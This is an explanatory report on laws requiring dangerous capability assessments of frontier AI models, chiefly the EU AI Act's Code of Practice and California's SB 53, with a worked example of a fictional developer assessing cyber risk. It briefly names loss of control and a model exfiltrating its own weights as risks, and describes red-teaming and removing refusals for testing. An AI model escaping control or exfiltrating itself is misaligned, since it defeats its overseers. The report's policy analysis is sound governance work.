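# Legal Requirements for Dangerous Capability Assessment of AI Models

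## What does it mean for the law to require a dangerous capability assessment?

A dangerous capability assessment is testing and analysis of whether an AI model can do, or help people do, things that could cause severe harm. Lawmakers are mostly concerned with mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over the model. A few years ago, the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, chose whether to do this work. Since 2024, the European Union, South Korea and the American states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some form of it.

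"Some form" matters a good deal here. Most of these laws do not actually order anyone to run a test.

### An example: the novice and the pathogen

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help an untrained person produce a dangerous pathogen. The developer recruits people with no laboratory background and randomly splits them into two groups. Everyone gets the same task, such as writing a plan for a laboratory procedure that resembles the hazardous one. One group can use only a web browser, while the other can also use the model. Specialists then grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. If the browser group gets 20 percent of the critical steps right and the model group gets 45 percent, researchers call the 25-percentage-point difference the model's uplift.

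A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation, and its result depends heavily on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's capabilities. A model that refuses every question will produce no uplift, whether or not it could help if it answered. Testers therefore often use a version that doesn't refuse, give it tools and refine the prompts. This effort is called elicitation, and two developers who run the same trial with different amounts of it can get quite different results.

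The assessment covers more than the evaluation. Someone still has to judge whether 25 points on paper would mean anything in a real laboratory, and whether the safeguards on the public version would hold against people determined to get around them. Deliberately trying to defeat those safeguards is called adversarial testing, or red-teaming.

The browser group also has a legal use. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do so by giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon, for example, but the definition excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere. A developer that never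 measured what novices can do with a browser would struggle to show whether this exclusion applies to its model.

### Five duties that are easy to confuse

A legislature worried about the pathogen can order several different things, and a law that imposes one of them need not impose the others.

The law can require developers to test their models. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (the Act's term for the most capable general models) to evaluate those models and carry out adversarial testing. A provider that only argued on paper that its model was harmless would be in breach.

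A looser law requires developers to assess the risk but lets them choose the method, as SB 53 does. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The law does not prescribe a novice trial, a number of participants or a pass mark. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends letting companies design their own practices, with public bodies checking their claims, because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. Skipping a novice trial is therefore a violation if the framework commits the developer to one before each release, but a violation is much harder to identify if the framework promises only "appropriate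 evaluations", which gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague.

A law can also require developers to publish or submit their results. SB 53 and the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* require a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The developer must also send the state summaries of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. These duties guard against developers withholding results and, because both laws prohibit materially misleading statements, against lying about them. They do much less to prevent a developer from doing a superficial assessment and reporting it honestly.

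If the law required a developer to admit a government or outside tester, someone other than the developer would run the novice trial, or at least repeat it. The European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it. California and New York only require a large developer to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part, and a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, but the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, and could do that from documents without testing the model.

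The last duty, to withhold a model that fails, is the rarest of the five, though it is probably what most people picture when they hear that the law requires safety testing. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), "nothing sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release" in California. Large developers there must describe how they review their assessments when deciding whether to deploy, but they make the decision themselves. A company could publish the 25-point uplift, explain why it finds the risk acceptable, and release the model, so long as its own framework allowed it. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but a provider does not need its approval before release.

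California may strengthen its requirements. In November 2026 the state published recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards, companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These changes would add outside testing and something close to a duty to withhold a model, but the legislature would have to act first.

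### Which models the duties reach

Ability would be the natural way to decide which models a law covers, but nobody knows a model's abilities until someone has assessed it. Legislators have settled for a quantity that developers can estimate before they start, the amount of computation used in training. A compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty applies. The usual approximation is:

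training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, so another four operations. (Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for those the right figure is the number of active parameters.)

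Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, close to the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and this model exceeds that threshold by a factor of more than three. The American states set their threshold at 10^26, and the model reaches little more than a third of that. Its developer would therefore have to evaluate the model under EU law but would have no obligations for it under California law. To cross the American threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

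The formula describes the main training run, but the three state laws also count computing power the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it later. Only a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must write a framework or summarize its risk assessments. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must publish details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but doesn't have to address pathogen risk.

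Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger because it measures effort. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* charts the frontier models of 2020 to 2025 on a scale from 10^22 to 10^27 operations, with California's threshold near the top. Cheaper computing brings more developers up to a fixed threshold, while better training methods let a developer achieve the same capabilities with fewer operations and stay under it. California's legislators acknowledged the problem in the findings of SB 53, which state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risk in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out; an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General do so by regulation.

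### From promises to statutes

Most of what these laws require began as voluntary promises by companies. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would put their systems through internal and external testing before release, including for biological and cyber risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model below those thresholds. No regulator could enforce this commitment to withhold models.

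California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have turned much of this into law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than 100 million dollars to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a means of shutting the model down. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the protocol had to include a testing procedure to establish whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, lists a separate duty to assess each covered model before its use or release. Under the bill's text, a developer could not release a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill also required yearly outside audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 percent after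 that, compared with a maximum of 1 million dollars per violation under SB 53.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) faulted the bill for applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" when a large system performed them. He called for rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quoted his concern that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". The law firm Goodwin attributes the veto to concerns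 about innovation. Wiener responded in a California State Senate press release that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

The objection about high-risk environments applies poorly to the pathogen case, because the danger is what the model can explain to a stranger, and even an ordinary public chatbot could explain it. The objection about size is better, since a small model might be dangerous too. Yet the law Newsom signed a year later kept the 10^26 compute threshold and changed the list of duties.

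That law was SB 53. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill that followed as "very light-touch". In the bill's findings, the legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It therefore made the framework compulsory for large developers and left out the ban on release.

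New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The replacement she signed in March 2026 drops the ban and, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, follows California's approach. Illinois adopted the same approach in July 2026 and added an audit requirement.

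The table shows the legal requirements as of early December 2026. China's rules are the oldest, and they are only partly comparable to the others because the tests they require deal mainly with prohibited content.

| Regime | Who is covered | Which of the five duties apply | Start date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Test, assess and report; admit testers if the Commission demands it; withhold only if the Commission orders it | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
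| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Assess and report; test or withhold only where the developer's own framework commits it to do so | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services supervises |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency administers |
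| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of AI systems above 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Assess and report to the ministry | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China, generative AI measures | Providers of public services able to influence opinion | Test and report; in practice, withhold until registration | 15 August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

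## What must developers test under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice?

The EU AI Act requires testing in a single clause, which does not specify dangers, methods or pass marks. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act either way.

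### Which models count

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to July 2026, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold has such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

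Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers usually learn this early, because they reserve computing power long in advance. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission then if the estimate is over the threshold. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is under the threshold has to keep tracking the total, even after release. The guidelines bind no one outside the Commission, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

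A provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The best candidate would be a model barely over the threshold when the leading models have used ten times as much computation. Safeguards will not qualify a model as an exception, because the Commission's view is that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks and that the safeguards are part of how the provider must manage them.

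The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons. A developer whose model crosses the threshold risks both designation and a fine if it doesn't notify the Commission. Releasing a model as open source doesn't remove it from the systemic-risk class. The Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their models pose systemic risk.

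### The testing clause, phrase by phrase

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattack. The AI Omnibus, a July 2026 regulation that simplified other parts of the Act, did not change these duties or the classification rules, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

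The testing clause begins with the words "perform model evaluation", so developers must test the model itself rather than the chatbot or other product that contains it. The distinction matters because a developer can put filters around its own chatbot and then sell the same model to other companies, which may build products without those filters.

The provider must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools", but testers are still working out how to measure many of the dangers. The Act relies on European harmonised standards to fill this gap. A provider that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Until one is published, providers may rely on a code of practice.

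The protocols must reflect "the state of the art", so tests that were adequate in 2025 may not be adequate now. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", the methods providers accept as best at the time. Under that definition, a developer whose tests are only as good as its competitors' does not meet the requirement.

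Evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", so developers have to red-team the model even if they have already tested it on a multiple-choice benchmark. They also have to keep records that the Commission can later ask to see.

Finally, the provider must do all this "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Most benchmarks that companies advertise, such as those for mathematics or coding, would not count unless they bear on one of those risks. A provider that found a serious problem and did nothing about it would also struggle to show that it had tested with a view to mitigation.

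The clause doesn't specify when testing must happen. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a provider might argue that it need not evaluate a model until release. But the Commission says in its guidelines that a model's lifecycle begins with the main pre-training run, and that the provider must assess the risks continuously from then on, with more thorough work before key decisions. The duty to assess and mitigate supports this reading, because it expressly covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Still, a court could prefer the narrower reading.

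It is harder to tell whether the Act covers models that a company never sells. The Act applies to providers that put models on the EU market. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, treats a model as on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, except for models with systemic risk. The Act's duties would therefore probably apply to a developer that used a model with systemic risk only in its own European offices, but it is much less clear that they would apply to one that used the model only in California.

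### Modified and older models

Many companies take a model that someone else has trained and train it further. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification creates a new model. According to the law firm Freshfields, the company becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the model of 3.6 × 10^25 operations in the earlier example, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

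Few companies will do that much training on someone else's model. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so a company could make a model considerably more dangerous without becoming its provider. The original developer is mainly responsible for foreseeing this. Under the Code, its safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks, and it must take into account how it distributes the model.

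Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027 according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm also notes that the Omnibus did not postpone the start of the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026. The extension could cause disputes because, under the guidelines, everything a provider later builds on one pre-training run is still the same model. A company might therefore claim the 2027 deadline for a recent product that it built on an old run.

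### Writing a framework

The Code has three chapters, and only the safety and security chapter deals with dangerous capabilities. A developer that signs this chapter takes on ten commitments, most of which form a cycle of assessment. The following example illustrates the cycle, using invented numbers for the company and its model.

Marlow, a developer that has signed the Code, plans a model, Marlow 4, with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Training it would take 6.0 × 10^25 operations, so Marlow notifies the Commission before training begins. Marlow must finish its safety framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before release. It must then send an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

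The framework's main job is to fix in advance how Marlow will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, it has to define tiers that describe what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. (A developer can use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four that every signatory must examine.) Marlow writes three tiers for cyber offence:

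- Tier 1: the model finds known flaws in small programs.
- Tier 2: the model takes over a simulated company network, from first entry to full control, in at least half of its attempts.
- Tier 3: the model does the same when skilled defenders are watching the network.

Marlow also writes down what it will do at each tier. Once a model reaches tier 2, Marlow will release it only if safeguards keep the expected extra damage from cyberattacks below €50 million a year. Marlow must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must also state when during training it will run quicker, mostly automated tests, and who is responsible for what. The Code suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development.

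METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template that developers can start from. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is based mainly on the Code. In a November 2025 version, METR (2025) marked which passages come from the Code and which from California's SB 53, so that a company can write one document for both.

### Choosing the risks and gathering evidence

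Marlow must examine four risks, whatever it thinks of its model. The first is that the model helps people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or cause accidents with such materials. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The third is cyber offence, in which the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws automatically or by letting less skilled attackers do more. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

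A developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to privacy and the concentration of power. But a developer has to pursue one of these risks only if it concludes that the risk is systemic and stems from its model, so two companies with similar models may pursue different risks.

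For each risk on the list, Marlow writes scenarios. In one cyber scenario, a criminal gang with modest skills uses Marlow 4 to break into hospital networks and demand ransoms.

Marlow then gathers evidence. It reads reports of past ransomware attacks and interviews people who investigate them, which gives it evidence that isn't about the model itself. The rest comes from evaluations. The Code lists methods including question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming, simulations and studies of human uplift like the pathogen trial described earlier. None of these is compulsory, but the Code does require some open-ended testing to catch behaviour that no one thought to look for. It also sets quality criteria and normally requires outside evaluators to run tests too.

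Marlow builds a simulated company network and tests whether a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests can take it over. The model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts.

### Estimating the risk and deciding whether to go ahead

A success rate in a simulation is a measure of capability. To get to a risk, Marlow has to work out how the capability could lead to harm, and then estimate how probable and how severe that harm is. It uses a simple model of the ransomware scenario:

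expected extra damage = number of gangs × share that get past the safeguards × extra successful attacks per gang × damage per attack

Marlow assumes that 200 gangs would try to use the model, that each one with full access would carry out an extra half an attack a year on average, and that an attack costs its victim €4 million. With no safeguards at all, the estimate is:

200 × 1 × 0.5 × €4 million = €400 million a year

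These inputs are mostly guesses. An average also hides rare attacks on targets such as a power grid, which are closer to cyber offence in the Code's sense, so Marlow would need a separate scenario for them. Still, the calculation is more than the Code requires, since a developer may give its estimate as a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a cell in a table that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". With numbers, the AI Office can at least see which assumption affects the result most.

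Next Marlow compares its results with its criteria. The model succeeded in 30 percent of attempts, and Marlow set the tier 2 threshold at 50 percent. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for the limits of the tests, later improvements in the model and the chance that safeguards fail. This is sensible because, with only 40 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 45 percent, and a gang might find better prompts than Marlow's testers did. Marlow's margin is half the threshold, so it treats any result above 25 percent as reaching tier 2, and the €50 million limit now applies.

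Marlow trains the model to refuse requests for help with attacks. Its red team still gets past the refusals 60 percent of the time, and if gangs did as well, the expected damage would be €240 million, far above the limit. Under the Code, Marlow may go ahead only once it has judged the risks acceptable. Until then it must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Marlow adds a system that detects and closes suspicious accounts, and it limits the model's most powerful hacking functions to vetted customers. The red team's success rate falls to 10 percent and the expected damage to €40 million. Marlow decides to release the model.

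Marlow also has to stop people from stealing the model, because a thief could remove the safeguards. The Code's minimum includes protection against insiders and against outside attackers without state backing. It describes the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Marlow must also consider any other attackers it expects, which for a model this capable ought to include governments. The security commitment lapses if anyone can already download a more capable model, since there would be little point in stealing this one.

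### What the Code leaves to the developer

Marlow followed the Code throughout, but it set nearly every important number itself. It chose the tiers, the size of the safety margin, the test, the scenarios and the €50 million limit. A rival with the same evidence and a limit of €250 million could have released the model after the first round of safeguards, when red-teamers were still bypassing them in more than half of their attempts.

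There are reasons to leave so much open. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge", and a limit they wrote into the Code in July 2025 might have looked arbitrary a year later. Developers also know their own models best. But they would lose money from delaying a release, and the Code lets them decide how much danger justifies a delay.

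The main restraint on developers is that they must justify both the criteria in their framework and their decision to release the model. The AI Office sees both justifications and could tell Marlow's rival that €250 million is too much, but neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure it could cite. A company can also change its framework. After a bad result, it could raise its limit and carry on, as long as it recorded how and why it had changed the framework and sent the AI Office the new version. That record would be embarrassing, and the embarrassment may restrain companies more than any other part of the arrangement.

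### The Model Report and what comes after

By the time Marlow 4 goes on the market, Marlow must give the AI Office access to its Model Report, the document signatories submit on a single model's risks. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers Marlow to be acting in good faith and Marlow promptly sends its reasons for releasing the model. Release needs no approval, so the model can be in use across Europe before the AI Office has finished reading the report.

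The report contains the results of every relevant evaluation and explains how Marlow ran and scored each one. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. For the ransomware scenario, these are €40 million and €400 million. Marlow must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples help readers judge how far to trust a low score, since they can show that the model failed a task because the testing software crashed.

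Marlow also has to state the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It writes that its estimate depends on the account monitoring, and that a reliable, public method of evading the monitoring would undermine the whole case. The report also covers how Marlow plans to develop the model over the next six months. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail, and developers only have to publish a summary as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

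Assessment continues after release. Suppose that four months later Marlow wants to let the model run many copies of itself in parallel, and the success rate on the simulated network rises to 55 percent. Because Marlow is making this change deliberately, it has to redo the assessment and update the report before customers get the feature. If outsiders discovered the same technique on their own, Marlow would have to update the report within a "reasonable" time of finding out. Even if nothing obvious happens, the developer of one of the most capable models on the market must normally update the report every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the developer will release a more capable one within a month.

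### Models that resemble ones already judged safe

Developers often release smaller or cheaper versions of a model, and full scrutiny of each one would be wasteful. The Code therefore relaxes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Suppose Marlow wants to release Marlow 4 Mini, with Marlow 4 as the reference model. Mini qualifies on cyber offence if it scores no higher than Marlow 4 on good lightweight benchmarks, Marlow foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, and nothing else about it suggests a materially greater risk. Marlow has to make this comparison separately for each risk, so Mini could qualify on cyber offence but not on manipulation, perhaps because Marlow trained it to be a more engaging companion.

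Under the exemption, Marlow does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If Mini qualifies on every risk, Marlow is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. Marlow must still identify the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and send a Model Report.

One weak point is that a model already on the market before the Code was published can serve as a safe reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Another is that the Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. Mini could apparently become the reference for the next model, and that model for the one after it. Minor increases could then add up to a significant one, and the Code has no rule that clearly requires a comparison with the first model in the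 series.

### Serious incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code sets deadlines for a first report and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of incidents, including the theft of a model's weights or their exfiltration by the model itself.

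| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

If a gang used Marlow 4 to permanently shut down a regional power supply, Marlow would have to file an initial report within two days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

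Developers have difficulty finding out about the incidents they must report. Victims of a ransomware attack, for example, rarely know whether the attackers used a model, or which one. The Code therefore expects developers to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers, and to tell users and other companies how to report them. Developers can also search their records of models run on their own servers, but they have no such records for downloaded copies that run elsewhere, so they may never learn of a reportable incident involving one.

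### Who signed, and what the others must do

In August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, and still offered the July 2025 version of the Code. The number of signatories means little for dangerous capabilities because the safety chapter concerns only the few companies that make the most advanced models. Most of these companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

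xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter. It has made the same testing commitments as the other signatories, but it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and objected to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. He had a point about the Act's text, which doesn't mention risk tiers, safety margins or five random samples. But Article 55 is so brief that any company trying to comply would have to invent similar measures, and Meta would have to defend its own version to the Commission. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the list of signatories.

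Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the Code's opening pages state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

A company that neither signs the Code nor meets a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. All four duties in Article 55 still apply to it. If Marlow had not signed, it could have skipped the tiers and chosen a different form of report, but it would still have had to test the model adversarially, assess and reduce the cyber risk, and report incidents. It would also have had to persuade the Commission that its approach was good enough,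 without an agreed document to compare it with.

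## How can the European Commission check a developer's assessment?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, test a model, order changes and fine the provider. It acts through the AI Office and is the only enforcer of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, though national regulators enforce much of the rest of the Act. In the first year after the providers' duties took effect, the AI Office could ask Marlow for evidence but could not make it answer.

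Suppose the Office reads the Model Report on Marlow 4 and doubts its main cyber result, 12 successes in 40 attempts on the simulated network. Staff suspect that Marlow's testers gave the model poor tools and that a competent gang would do better. If so, the expected damage may exceed the €50 million limit Marlow set for itself.

### Dialogue and requests for information

The Office would normally start with an informal conversation, which it calls a technical compliance dialogue. It held these throughout the year before its powers began. The European Commission describes them as "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases that dialogue doesn't settle. The Office doesn't need a specific trigger to open a dialogue. Marlow could decline to take part, but that would make the Office more likely to use its formal powers.

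The next step is a formal request under the European Commission's *Article 91*. Even without suspecting a breach, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires Marlow to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Model Report need contain only five samples, so the Commission might ask for full records of all 40 attempts and of any earlier runs that Marlow left out. The request must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines. Marlow's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but Marlow remains responsible for what they send.

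The Commission seems to use this power in two stages. Its first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. Article 91 does not set out these two stages, so the Commission could presumably fine a company without sending a second request.

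### Testing the model

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself to check compliance, but only if the information it requested was insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, even if it hasn't requested information first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

The Act mentions access to source code and access through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send inputs to a model. Marlow's ordinary API would help little here, because the public version refuses to help with attacks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host the model, the means to inspect and modify its state as it runs, and every level of access that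 the company's own employees have. The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be. With enough capacity, the Office could run 400 attempts instead of 40. If the model still succeeded 30 percent of the time, the plausible range for its true success rate would narrow from 18–45 percent to about 26–35 percent.

The Commission can also make Marlow switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, Marlow could read the test questions, learn which dangers the Commission is investigating, and train its next model to perform well on the same test.

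The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Marlow can object in writing that an expert isn't independent, but it can't veto the appointment. The rule on contracts is sensible, but many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for the companies that build them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as very thin.

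### The scientific panel

The Commission can also choose its experts from the scientific panel, 60 specialists it appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The Commission lists Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code, among the members.

The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It needs a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if a third of its members support doing so.

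An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but it gives the Office a reason to test a model even if the provider has answered every question. That would help if the Office had complete answers from Marlow but suspected that Marlow's testing was poor.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Suppose the Office's own test produces a success rate of 70 percent. *Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" measures, and a provider that doesn't comply can be fined. The Commission can require Marlow to reduce the risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The article requires only that these stronger measures be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect good evidence.

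The Commission can require providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of EU representatives, but the article oddly omits Article 55, which contains the testing duties. If Marlow had done no adversarial testing, the Commission could fine it for the infringement, or test the model itself and then order mitigation, but it apparently couldn't use this clause to order Marlow to run the tests.

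Marlow could avoid an order by offering to restrict the model's hacking functions further. The Commission could then make that commitment binding and close the matter.

The developer has a right to be heard before the Commission takes most measures. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* applies the procedural rights in the EU's regulation on product surveillance, which requires authorities to state their exact grounds and normally to allow at least ten working days for a response.

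The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens any proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and evidence that at first sight shows an infringement. This is the closest EU law comes to a power to stop a release in advance. A provider might well challenge this power, because the regulation rests on Articles 92 and 101 of the Act, and neither mentions interim measures.

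### Fines

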